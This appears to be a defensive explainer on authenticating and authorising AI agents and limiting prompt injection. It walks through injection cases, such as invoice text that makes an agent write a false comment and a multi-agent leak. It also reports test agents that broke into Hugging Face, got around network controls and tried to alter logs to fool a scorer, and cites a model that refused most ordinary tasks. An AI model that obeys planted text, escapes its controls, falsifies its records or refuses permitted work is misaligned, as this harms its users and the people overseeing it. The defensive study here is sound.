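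Delegation is the best of these for most office work, but the log doesn't show who is to blame when something goes wrong. It lists the same two names whether Ben asked for something improper or the agent misread a proper request, so a firm that wants to know which happened also has to keep a record of the request.

### One invoice, from login to expiry

Ben asks his agent to compare a glass supplier's $8,400 invoice with the purchase order and the delivery note, then add a comment saying whether they match. The steps below mostly follow *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026). Engineers from OpenAI, Amazon Web Services, Okta and other companies wrote this draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The permission names and exact lifetimes are invented.

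The agent first proves which program it is. Kasselman and colleagues treat it as a workload, meaning a running program that does a job. When the agent starts, the firm's computing platform checks details such as which machine it is on and whether its code is the approved version. If the checks pass, the platform issues a credential that expires within an hour and is tied to a private key, a secret number the agent uses to sign messages. Other programs can check the signature without learning the number.

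This credential replaces the API key that many agents use now. Kasselman and colleagues call unchanging API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity, partly because they don't identify their holder and are hard to replace. They also rule out giving the language model access to any credential. The program around the model holds the credentials instead, so text planted in an invoice can't make the model reveal them.

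Workload identity proves that the approved program is running in the approved place, but not that it is behaving well. OpenAI's test agents could have passed such a check while they were breaking into Hugging Face.

The agent now needs Ben's consent, so it sends him to the firm's login service, which OAuth calls an authorisation server. He signs in there, so the agent never sees his password, and the page lists what the agent wants to do. When he approves, the login service records his decision and sends the agent a one-time code. To exchange this code for a token, the agent must prove its own identity. It must also present a random secret it generated before sending Ben to the page, so a thief who intercepts the code can't use it.

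If Ben is away from his desk, the login service can send the request to his phone. If he clicks "Approve" in the agent's own window, Kasselman and colleagues require the login service to turn that click into a recorded grant before it counts as approval. This makes sense because a compromised agent controls its own window and could report a click that never happened.

OAuth leaves the record of consent with the login service. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes that the agent carry the evidence instead, using a token that identifies the user, another that identifies the agent, and a delegation token that the user has digitally signed. A service could then check for itself that the user had authorised the agent, for which actions, and until when.

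In the ordinary version, the login service issues one token with contents like these:

| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| User | Ben | Shows whose authority the agent is using |
| Agent | Invoice checker | Shows which program is acting |
| Audience | Finance system | Tells every other service to refuse the token |
| Scope | Read invoices, orders and delivery notes; add comments | Excludes payments |
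| Expiry | Ten minutes after issue | Limits how long a stolen copy works |
| Key fingerprint | Matches the agent's private key | Stops anyone without the key from using the token |

When the agent requests the invoice, the finance system checks that the login service signed the token, that the token is meant for the finance system and hasn't expired, and that its scope covers the request. It should also check that Ben himself is allowed to see this invoice.

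With a holder-bound token, in the last row of the table, a thief also needs the agent's private key, because the agent must sign each request with it. The signature covers the action, the web address and the token itself. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tested a common form of this method, DPoP, with one legitimate request and seven kinds of misuse, including a stolen token without the key and a copied signature. The service accepted the legitimate request and refused the others. Eight checks on one implementation show only that the method works as designed, and it won't stop an intruder who controls the agent's machine, because that intruder can make the agent sign.

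The delivery note is a poor scan, so the invoice agent passes it to a helper agent that reads scanned documents. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) argues that a helper should have its own identity and get only the tools and data its task needs, rather than inherit everything from the agent that started it. OAuth supports this through token exchange. The invoice agent presents its token to the login service and requests one for the helper that only allows it to read delivery notes. The new token names Ben and both agents.

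*Bounded Agents* points out that the standard for token exchange records who passed authority to whom, but doesn't make each token carry less authority than the one before. The login service needs its own rule for that, which a proposed extension, *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), would make compulsory. Another approach is to build the limit into the token itself. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys systems that use cryptography to stop anyone who receives delegated access from passing on more than they got.

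Inside the finance system, several smaller programs may handle one request. If they pass the agent's token around, a copy may end up in a log file. Kasselman and colleagues recommend swapping the agent's token for a transaction token, which works for one operation with fixed details. A thief who found the transaction token couldn't use it to change an amount or start a different operation.

Both agents' tokens expire after ten minutes. The agent took only two minutes, but the login service isn't notified when the task is finished, so the token keeps working. Someone who copied a token without holder binding could use it for the remaining eight minutes, long enough for nearly 29,000 requests at the speed of the attack on Perplexity. Short expiry gives less protection than it did when thieves worked at human speed, so narrow scopes and request limits now matter more.

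A thief who copies a refresh token can get around short expiry times by fetching new access tokens. One defence is rotation, in which the login service replaces the refresh token every time the agent uses it. If the thief and the agent both use the same refresh token, the service receives it twice and can detect that something is wrong. This only works while the agent is still running. If a firm abandons an agent without cancelling its credentials, the thief may be the only one using the refresh token, so the service never receives a duplicate. For a two-minute task that Ben starts himself, the agent doesn't need a refresh token.

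### Keeping the secret away from the agent

The customer database at Ana's firm accepts only an API key, so none of this works there. Instead, a broker can hold the key for the agent. When the agent needs to correct an address, it asks the broker, which makes the call and returns the result. An intruder who takes over the agent can't copy the key, because the agent doesn't have it.

The intruder can still send requests to the broker. If the broker carries out any request that the key permits, it prevents theft of the key but leaves the agent's access as broad as before. *SUDP* (2026), a proposed protocol, narrows that access by having the user approve one exact operation. The broker checks the approval, carries out only that operation, and never gives the agent anything reusable. The database doesn't have to change, because it still receives its usual key.

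*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports a test of a credential broker, run by the broker's own makers. In the test, an agent completed a call to an outside service without holding a reusable credential, and the broker sent no credentials to unrelated addresses. The makers concede that least privilege and approval of individual actions are "where the remaining risk lives".

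A broker, like a secrets store, holds many secrets in one place. A firm should therefore limit which keys each agent can request, and protect the broker more carefully than it protects any agent.

### Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Developers download its software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents, such as one for searching a customer database. It may run on the user's computer or remotely, over the internet.

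The first version of the Model Context Protocol, from November 2024, didn't require remote servers to check who was connecting. Later revisions added OAuth and required servers to check that each token was issued for them. Authorisation is still optional in the current version, *Authorization* (2026). A server that supports it refuses an agent that has no token and directs the agent to where it can get one. The server should also list the scopes the agent needs. The tokens are ordinary ones that aren't bound to their holder.

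MCP also forbids a server from forwarding the agent's token to another service. For example, a server that connects Ben's agent to the firm's bank must get its own token from the bank's login service. According to MCP's *Security Best Practices*, if the server forwarded the agent's token instead, the bank's log could show the wrong source for the request, and a thief with a stolen token could use the server as a relay.

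The protocol lets agents start with little access and request more when they need it. Ben's agent might begin with permission to read invoices. When it tries to add a comment, the server returns an error identifying the missing scope, and the agent asks Ben to approve it. This is a good way to avoid standing access, but permissions accumulate because agents are supposed to request each new scope together with all their earlier ones, to avoid losing them. After ten different tasks, the agent may hold the permissions for all ten. Starting each task with a fresh token would prevent this.

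The scopes an agent starts with can also be too broad. If a server doesn't specify which scopes a request needs, the agent falls back to requesting every scope the server advertises. If the server also advertises every possible scope, which the guidance lists as a common mistake, well-behaved agents will request them all.

Many servers don't get this far. A separate team based mainly at Fudan University found 7,973 live servers on the public internet (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*).

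| How the server checks who is connecting | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| Unchanging token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |

Most of the unprotected servers the team sampled were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. One was a real company's customer database, which let anyone who connected look up more than 5,000 records. In a different sample, *Exposed by Design* (2026) found that 380 of 414 servers (92%) lacked OAuth, compared with about 70% in the Fudan study. It also counted 687 tools that offered to run operating-system commands without requiring a credential.

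Using OAuth doesn't guarantee that a server is secure either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used it and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. They could test only servers that let new programs register automatically, and had to exclude 316 because of strict corporate access controls. The sample therefore probably lacks the best-protected servers, so finding flaws in every server tested doesn't mean that all OAuth servers have them.

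Flaws in automatic registration affected 96.6% of the servers tested. MCP's guidance describes how an attacker can exploit this feature. Suppose an MCP server uses a single identity to request access to a file service for many agents. After Ben approves it once, the file service leaves a cookie in his browser to avoid asking again. An attacker registers a malicious program with the MCP server and sends Ben a link. When Ben clicks it, the file service finds the cookie and skips the approval page, and the attacker gets access to Ben's files. To prevent this, the MCP server itself has to get Ben's approval for each new program. The July 2026 version of MCP keeps automatic registration only for compatibility with older systems, and recommends that programs instead identify themselves with a web address their makers control.

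### What a scope can't express

Ben asked about one invoice, but his agent's token lets it read every invoice that he can. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists what an ordinary scope such as "read files" leaves out: the purpose, the relevant documents, who may receive them, how many requests the agent may make, and an end date tied to the task. Similarly, *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that a scope can permit transfers but can't limit the agent to a transfer of $100 to Bob.

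Scopes also can't rule out combinations of permitted actions. An agent may need to read confidential documents and send email, but *Bounded Agents* notes that a token with both permissions can't stop it from emailing those documents to an outsider. A service that sees only the email can't determine where the text came from.

It isn't always clear which scope is narrowest. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines Google's published catalogue of 517 APIs, where developers can often choose among several scopes, any one of which permits the same action. Suppose one scope allows an agent to read every file, and another allows it to read and change only the files it created. Neither scope includes all the permissions of the other. The better choice depends on whether the firm is more worried about leaks or damage, so software can't simply pick the scope with "the least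 privilege".

An OAuth extension named Rich Authorization Requests allows much more specific permissions, down to a single payment. But the agent has to know the details when it asks for access, and Ben's agent may find out only halfway through its task that it also needs last year's contract.

Payment systems have gone furthest in limiting agents' credentials, perhaps because a payment has only a few details that matter. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Google's protocol for agents' payments has the user sign a mandate that includes a digital fingerprint of the transaction, which no longer matches if the amount changes. Researchers have proposed making each mandate usable only once, so that an agent can't reuse a genuine approval to pay the same bill again.

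For other work, a person or a system has to turn a plain-language request into permissions. *Beyond OAuth* does this automatically by working out exactly which operations a request implies. In tests on AgentDojo, a standard set of attacks on agents, and on a separate open-source assistant, it allowed every legitimate task and blocked every malicious action. But benchmark tasks usually have a clear right answer, unlike a request such as "Sort out this invoice". In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, researchers avoided this problem by writing the permissions for each task in advance, which a firm with thousands of different requests can't do.

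Using a model to choose an agent's permissions makes limited credentials practical, but it adds another model that can be wrong. Cryptography can stop the permissions from growing later but can't correct a bad initial choice. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* suggests a compromise in which software translates plain-language permissions into formal rules that people can inspect.

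### Too many prompts

Asking people to approve each action may not make up for broad scopes, because they can get too many prompts to read carefully. If Ben's agent checks 60 invoices a day and asks him twice about each, he gets 120 prompts, nearly all harmless, and will probably soon click "Approve" without reading. Asking for too much at once can instead lead people to refuse, since according to MCP's guidance they turn down long lists of permissions. It is better to ask Ben rarely, about things that he can judge and that matter, such as a supplier's new bank details.

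The developers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) call repeated consent requests one of the biggest problems for companies. In June 2026, the project released a stable version of an extension that moves consent decisions from users to administrators, who choose which groups of staff may use which servers. When an employee logs in, their agent connects to all the servers approved for them, with no further prompts.

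This gives the firm one policy and one record of access, and it stops Ben from connecting a personal account by mistake. But the policy depends on Ben's job, not on what he has asked the agent to do. When he needs only the invoices, his agent may also be connected to the design files and the project tracker. The extension removes a check that Ben may not have been doing properly, and a firm that uses it should replace that check with narrower permissions for each task.

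### Delegation between organisations

Suppose the invoice and the purchase order disagree, and Ben's agent needs to check the supplier's records. The supplier's login service has no record of Ben. Under the method that Kasselman and colleagues recommend, the agent asks its own firm's login service for a signed statement addressed to the supplier's login service, which checks the statement and issues a token under its own rules.

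This works only if the supplier trusts the firm's login service, and the new token can lack restrictions that the old one had. If Ben's agent may read only delivery notes but the supplier has a single scope for all order records, the new token will give the agent access to all of those records. Zhou and Zhang stress that permission at one boundary doesn't establish permission at the next. For example, an agent that may open a document doesn't necessarily have the right to send it to another company's agent.

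Such chains are common. Of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested, 81 (68%) passed requests on to another service. Yet *AI Identity* finds no widely deployed token format that lets a service verify the whole chain of delegation. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a formal proof that one unverifiable agent undermines verification for every agent after it.

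Delegated work can also continue after the permission for it has ended. Ben may cancel the check while a helper is still reading, or leave the firm while a message is waiting to go out. Zhou and Zhang argue that services should verify permission both when the agent first requests an action and when the action takes effect.

Agents can also delegate without passing on a token. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent with few permissions can persuade one with more to act for it. Ben's agent can't issue a refund, but it might send a message that leads the supplier's agent to issue one. Each agent would use only its own valid credentials, and investigators would have trouble deciding which company was responsible. The receiving agent should therefore check what the sender is allowed to request, as well as what it is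 allowed to do itself.

### Standards in late 2026

No finished standard covers the whole invoice example. The closest is the draft by Kasselman and colleagues. By 9 September 2026, an IETF working group on workload identity had adopted it and replaced it with the group's own version. This makes it a likely basis for a future standard, but the working group can still change it. In July, a team including an engineer at Alibaba submitted *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (2026), which addresses the same problem by combining OAuth extensions in a different way to cover consent and chains of delegation.

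IDPro's *Assembly Required*, which shares an author with the Kasselman draft, says "we don't have a standards gap. We have an assembly gap." This is largely true of the early steps in the example. Workload identity, OAuth consent, short-lived tokens and checks on a token's audience all exist, and large companies already use them. A firm has little reason to wait for a new standard before replacing its agents' permanent API keys.

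It is less true of the later steps. The draft doesn't explain how to turn a request into a list of permissions, and it says the method for asking Ben on his phone is poorly suited to approvals an agent needs partway through a task. *AI Identity* and *Bounded Agents* identify gaps in verifying chains and in narrowing access at each step. Until standards fill those gaps, firms would benefit from keeping chains short, especially those that lead to other companies.

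Even complete standards wouldn't stop an agent from misusing access it properly holds. Ben's agent has to be able to comment that an invoice matches the order. If the supplier hides text in the invoice telling the agent to write this even when the two don't match, the agent may comply. If it does, it will still prove its identity, present a narrow, unexpired token and sign the request with the right key, so the finance system will accept the false comment.

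## Limiting the damage a misled agent can do

The supplier got a false comment into the finance system just by putting some text where Ben's agent would read it, without having to steal or forge anything.

A language model receives Ben's request, the descriptions of the agent's tools and the words on the invoice as one run of text. In older software, a program that looks up a customer in a database can send the command and the customer's name separately, so the database treats the name as data even if it looks like a command. Models have no equivalent. Li and colleagues point out that plain text acts as code in an agent, so text that the agent picks up along the way can determine what it does next. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, call this failure "instruction boundary collapse". Developers can label outside text as data, and AI companies train models to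 respect such labels. Models usually do, but no software enforces this.

### One line in a letter

Suppose the customer who moved ends the letter by asking any software that reads it to record that the customer likes pineapple. Ana asks her agent to correct the address, and the agent uses its mail token to fetch the letter. The program around the model adds the letter to the model's input, after Ana's request. The model treats the request about pineapple as part of the job and sends the database both the new address and the note. The database checks the agent's API key, which permits changes to every field, and saves both. The agent then tells Ana that it has corrected the address.

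The note does no harm, but a request to forward Ana's mail or change a supplier's bank details would travel the same way.

Ana's agent has become a confused deputy, a problem that the programmer Norm Hardy named in 1988. Hardy described a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, at a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there, but the folder also held the company's billing records. A customer told the compiler to save some output under the name of the billing file, and it overwrote the bills. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to determine whose authority to use.

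The usual remedy doesn't help Ana. It makes each request carry the requester's own authority, as delegation does when an intern asks a shared agent for a contract. But the customer never makes a request that a service could check, and the agent writes the note under the authority it has for Ana's task.

### Guarantees and better odds

Training and filters make an agent less likely to obey planted text. The other common defences can rule out some outcomes if a condition holds.

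| Defence | What it rules out | Condition | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to resist | Nothing | – | Attacks unlike those in training |
| Filters on incoming text | Nothing | – | Reworded attacks |
| Separating instructions from outside text | Actions that the user's request didn't call for | The software around the model works correctly | Wrong details within permitted actions |
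| Never combining private data, outside text and outward communication | Theft of private data through the agent | The firm has found every outward channel | Damage inside the firm |
| Sandboxes and network limits | Connections that the firm hasn't permitted | The sandbox has no exploitable flaw | Misuse of permitted connections |
| Human approval | The action going ahead without a person's consent | The service enforces it, not the agent | A person who approves without checking |

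### Training models to resist

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to mislead 13 models from 2025. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models that were better at other tasks were only slightly better at resisting. *INFUSE* (2026), which tested 19 models over 41,824 runs, also found that capability alone doesn't make a model robust.

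Newer models resist attacks better. The Decoder reports that on a benchmark from Gray Swan, the firm that ran the competition, attackers' success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. In Anthropic's own software, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios.

These rates are less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through a graphical interface. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had got through 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with extra safeguards switched on. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, about two dozen would nearly always have been enough, so some situations must have been much harder to attack than others. In a restricted coding environment, the same model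 withstood all 200 attempts. A firm therefore needs attack success rates measured over many attempts on the kind of agent it runs.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports the hardest recent test. Attacking agents could make up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. The most resistant model, Gemini 4 Argon, held out in 87% of scenarios after 150 attempts and in 66% after 320. None of the other six models held out in more than 10%.

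The attacker's strength made a large difference. When the attacking agents ran on older Gemini models, Argon withstood 150 attempts in practically every scenario. It held out in about 97% of scenarios when they ran on Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, two Chinese models, and in 87% when they ran on Argon itself. A model that withstands current attackers may therefore fail as attackers start using stronger models.

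The researchers made the test deliberately harsh by switching off Google's defences outside the model and having the attackers aim for harmless, irrelevant actions, which a model has less reason to refuse than theft. But old attacks can be too easy a test. Fewer than 1% of the attacks reused from Gray Swan's competition succeed against recent Gemini models.

Caution may also make an agent less useful. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 ordinary tasks with no attack present. They suspect the model was more cautious because it recognised a well-known prompt injection benchmark, in which case customers would see fewer refusals.

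### Filters and what they block

A filter is a separate program, often a small model, that looks for planted instructions before the agent acts on them. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared three filters with other defences on AgentDyn, a set of 60 tasks in shopping, daily life and software work. The table shows the results averaged over four models.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
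|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Repeating the user's request after outside text | 48% | 34% |
| PromptGuard2 (filter) | 48% | 33% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 11% | 2% |
| ProtectAI (filter) | 1% | 1% |
| DRIFT (holds the agent to a plan) | 25% | 3% |
| CaMeL (separates instructions from data) | 0% | 0% |
| ROPE (checks where values came from) | 37% | 0.3% |

The two strict filters stopped attacks largely by keeping the agent from doing its work. PromptGuard2 let through nearly all the work but also a third of the attacks. Filters struggle because ordinary office mail is full of instructions. Either a colleague or a thief could write "Please send the report to Alice." *INFUSE* adds that filters built for chatbots transfer poorly to agents.

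Attackers can also practise against a filter. Kurakin and colleagues describe how, in 2025, Milad Nasr and others adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defences. The attacks' success rates rose from nearly zero to over 90%.

Ma and colleagues designed ROPE themselves, and all four models are old (the newest are from 2025). The absolute rates would be different today, but the trade-off between blocking attacks and allowing legitimate work is more likely to still hold.

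### Separating instructions from outside text

CaMeL divides the agent's work between two copies of a model. The first, the planner, receives Ana's request but never the letter. It writes a short program that finds the letter, extracts the new address, compares it with the contract amendment, and updates the record if they match. The second copy reads the letter and returns the address, but it has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and can apply rules such as "send private data only to people who may read it".

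The line about pineapple can't add a step, because the planner wrote the program without seeing that line. This is guaranteed however cleverly somebody words the letter. But the letter can still affect the results of the planned steps. It might lead the second copy to return the wrong address, and then only the comparison with the contract would catch the mistake.

How much CaMeL lowers an agent's success rate depends heavily on the work. It completed no tasks on AgentDyn, where an agent must often change its plan after reading something. On another set of professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. They had first told the models the format of each tool's results, which a planner needs to know because it never sees the results. CaMeL therefore suits work with predictable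 steps, such as checking invoices, better than open-ended research.

ROPE lets the agent read everything and change its plan, but checks the sensitive fields, such as the recipient of a payment, before the agent pays, sends, deletes or changes anything. The value in each field must appear in a source that the task allows, which can be the user's request, a message from an authenticated sender whom the user named, or the user's own protected records. Ma and colleagues prove that a value found only in text an attacker could write can't reach a sensitive field. The proof assumes that the platform reports sources truthfully, that attackers can't alter the protected records, and that somebody has listed every sensitive field.

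Across two sets of tests, 51 of about 3,400 attacks still succeeded. In 23, the attack changed what the agent told the user, for example by making it recommend a hotel the attacker was promoting. In 21, the agent sent harmful text to a legitimate recipient, such as a phishing link to a colleague the user had named. In the other seven, the user had told the agent to take a sensitive detail from text that an attacker could change. Ben's false comment would also get through, because ROPE can't judge whether free text is true.

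ROPE also blocked legitimate tasks. One user asked an agent to pay an electricity bill, but ROPE blocked the payment because the payee's account number appeared only in the bill. This is annoying for a home user, but a finance department might want it, since a false account number on an invoice would look the same.

### The combination to avoid

To steal data through an agent, an outsider needs the agent to read text the outsider can influence, have access to private data, and be able to send something out. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. In an example from Li and colleagues, a poisoned web page leads a browsing agent to read the user's calendar and send the entries to an attacker's server.

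Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. If Ben's agent has to read suppliers' invoices and private contracts, the firm can remove its access to email.

It is hard to find every way an agent could send data out. An agent that can't send email may still be able to open a web address with the stolen data written into it, or add a comment to a document that the supplier can see. The rule also doesn't prevent sabotage, since an agent with no outward channel can still delete records. And removing an ability may defeat the agent's purpose. An agent that answers customers' questions about their orders needs all three abilities, so the firm would have to limit them instead, for example by letting the agent see only the order of the customer it is answering.

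Splitting the work between two agents helps only if they don't pass text to each other freely. Otherwise the agent that reads invoices can pass a planted instruction to the one that sends mail, and together they have the combination of abilities the firm wanted to avoid.

### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox is a closed-off computer environment where an agent can run programs without touching anything else. Network limits block connections to any address the firm has not permitted. Together they are very useful for agents that write and run code, because a misled agent can damage only the sandbox and whatever it can reach from there.

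Sandboxes offer much less protection with Ana's agent, because any damage it did would go through the same database connection it needs for its work, which the firm has to permit. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) similarly notes that if a sandbox permits email, a misled agent can put sensitive data in a plausible message.

The guarantee also fails if the sandbox has a flaw. While trying to reach the internet, one of OpenAI's test agents got around the outbound network controls through the server that supplied its software packages.

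### Human approval of irreversible acts

Approval is best reserved for actions that nobody can undo, such as paying an outside account, publishing something, or deleting the only copy. A firm can shorten that list by making more actions reversible. If the customer database keeps old versions of each record, Ana can remove the note about pineapple whenever she notices it. If the finance system holds payments for a day, Ben's colleagues have time to catch a bad one.

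A misled agent may describe a payment falsely, so the request for approval should show details that the finance system takes from the payment itself. In 34 of the 41 scenarios in Gray Swan's competition, an attack counted only if the agent's final reply gave no sign of it, and people still found thousands of attacks that worked.

Ben also needs something to check an account number against, because he can't tell whether it is genuine by looking at it. He can compare it with the number on file, or ring the supplier on a phone number that didn't come from the invoice.

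A check like ROPE's could determine when to ask Ben. In Ma and colleagues' runs without attacks, ROPE's refusals contributed to failure in 96 of 411 tasks, or 23%. If each refusal became a question, Ben would answer about 14 a day for his 60 invoices, instead of 120. Routine invoices might need fewer, since most come from suppliers whose details are already on file. None of these tests included a person who approved or refused actions, so there is no comparable success rate for approval.

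### When agents pass text to each other

Protecting each agent separately doesn't protect the group. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent gave tasks to two others, all three using CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague named Julie. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The agent that read the database and the agent in charge both treated the instruction as data. But the agent in charge put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treats the requests it receives as trusted. The messaging agent sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to an outside address.

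Researchers have proposed giving agents two channels. Instructions go through one, and anything that came from a tool goes through the other, which the receiving agent's planner can't see. Software enforces the separation. They tested the design with 949 attack cases for each of five models.

| Protection | Average share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% |
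| CaMeL with separate channels between agents | 0.0% |

Once each agent used CaMeL, the extra channel lowered task success on the professional tasks by only about 3 percentage points. The 12.9% comes mostly from two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any protection, but the test used a fixed set of attacks, so this doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is immune. The 0.2% is more worrying than it looks because every successful attack came through the same gap between agents, which an attacker who knew about it could target.

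Li and colleagues note that agents also often share folders and stored memories, where a planted instruction can remain after the agent that first read it has finished. If Ana's agent saves the customer's letter in a shared folder, another agent may read the line about pineapple a month later, when nobody remembers where it came from.

Tools can also carry instructions, because the model reads a description of each one. Whoever controls that description can try to mislead every agent that connects. CaMeL and ROPE both treat these descriptions as trusted, so their guarantees don't cover a poisoned one. Add-ons can be worse. In OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, they run inside the program that connects agents to messaging services, with that program's privileges. A firm can reduce this risk by approving one version of each tool and reviewing every update before its agents receive it.

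### Teams that check less

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found that agents in a team often check for mistakes less than an agent working alone. In one experiment, agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep average costs under $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. Some runs used a single agent, and others used a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

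With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. In a second experiment, in which agents built a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points, so a model's gap on one task is a poor predictor of its gap on another.

In the sepsis experiment, teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. Those three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The programmers tended to stick to their own parts, which is sensible individually but leaves nobody responsible for the whole program. The explanation fits the recommender less well, since it held consistently for only one model there.

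Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the instructions told reviewers to look for safety problems, and neither did group chat. It worked better for the manager to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by an estimated 26 percentage points, though it worked unevenly across models. Adding a written safety document raised the gain to 32 points, and this combination was the most reliable arrangement.

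The experiments give a reason to doubt that a large group of agents will notice a planted instruction. They don't show that a safety lead would stop one, because all five models were Claude models and nobody attacked the teams. A lead would also read the same text as the other agents, and its authority over every file would make it a valuable target for attackers.

### Independent layers of control

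OpenAI concluded from the July breach that no single control is reliable enough. It recommends that firms protect each security objective with several overlapping, independent controls, covering prevention, detection and mitigation. Agents can search for mistakes at machine speed, so they may well find the one misconfigured setting in an otherwise sound system. An agent that finds it would still have to get past the other controls.

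Whether controls fail independently matters more than how many there are. If each control lets through 10% of attacks and they fail independently, two let through 10% of 10%, or 1%, and three let through 0.1%. But if half of each control's failures come from a weakness they all share, 5% of attacks get past every control, however many there are.

| Number of controls | Attacks that get through if failures are independent | The same, with a shared weakness |
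|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.0% |

When the controls share a weakness, each one still performs just as well when tested alone, but any beyond the second add almost no protection. If an attacker makes 100 separate attempts against three controls, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 10% if the controls fail independently and over 99% if they share the weakness.

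Safeguards can share weaknesses if they rely on the same model. A firm might use one model as the agent, as a filter, and to summarise actions for the person who approves them. Text that misleads the model in one role could mislead it in all three. Buying models from different companies helps less than it would if their weaknesses were unrelated. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against several companies' models. However, contestants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, so the result may overstate how much the models' weaknesses overlap.

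Controls of different kinds are less likely to all fail at once. In Ben's case, three controls would work even if planted text completely fooled the model. The agent's token can exclude permission to make payments, the finance system can refuse any account number that isn't on file, and a colleague in another department can phone the supplier before adding a new number.

The three controls can still share a weakness outside the model. If one administrator's account can widen the token's permissions, edit the list of accounts and mark the phone call as done, an intruder who takes over that account can remove all three controls. The firm should therefore divide those powers between accounts. It should also keep testing the controls, because a harmless-looking change elsewhere can switch one off without anyone noticing. OpenAI suggests that firms use their own attack agents to try continuously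 to break the controls.

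## Detecting intrusions and revoking access quickly

Some intruders will get past every control. The damage they do then depends on how quickly the firm detects them and revokes their access.

### What to log

Suppose an agent opens 400 files at three in the morning. To judge whether that is a problem, the security team needs to know which agent it was, whom it was acting for, what task it was doing, and which credential and tool it used.

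| Field | Ordinary entry | Entry to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Sales assistant | Sales assistant |
| User | Ana | Ana |
| Credential | File-store token no. 712 | File-store token no. 712 |
| Tool and action | File store: open one contract | File store: open 400 files |
| Task | Check a customer's new address | Check a customer's new address |
| Came from | The firm's own server | An unfamiliar address |

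The token permits everything in the last column, so the entry looks wrong only when someone compares it with the task and the usual address.

The services should write these entries themselves, because a compromised agent could report false ones. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes test agents that tried to erase or alter their own message logs to fool an automatic scorer, though the attempts OpenAI observed didn't affect the logs its monitors read. The task recorded in each entry should come from Ana's own request, saved before the agent reads any outside content. Like the inventory, the log should identify credentials without containing them.

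### Why ordinary agent work hides an intruder

Security teams have long treated certain behaviour as suspicious, such as working at night, opening hundreds of files in a minute or searching a computer for configuration files. Deployed agents do all of this every day. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) found that agents now set off 2.5 times as many "detection leads" as people do. These are events that may deserve a closer look, though most turn out to be harmless. Expert Insights' *AI Agents Now Trigger Risky Endpoint Behavior At 2.5 Times The Rate* (2026) treats the figure as a sign that agents have become the main source of risky behaviour on company computers. But the figure may reflect the design of detection tools just as much, because their baselines for normal activity come mostly from human behaviour.

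Elastic, which sells security-monitoring software, advises against exempting approved agents from alerts. An intruder who took over an approved agent would be exempt too. Elastic instead recommends filtering out specific harmless behavior, such as a coding agent repeatedly installing software, while still raising an alert whenever any program collects passwords or sends data somewhere unusual.

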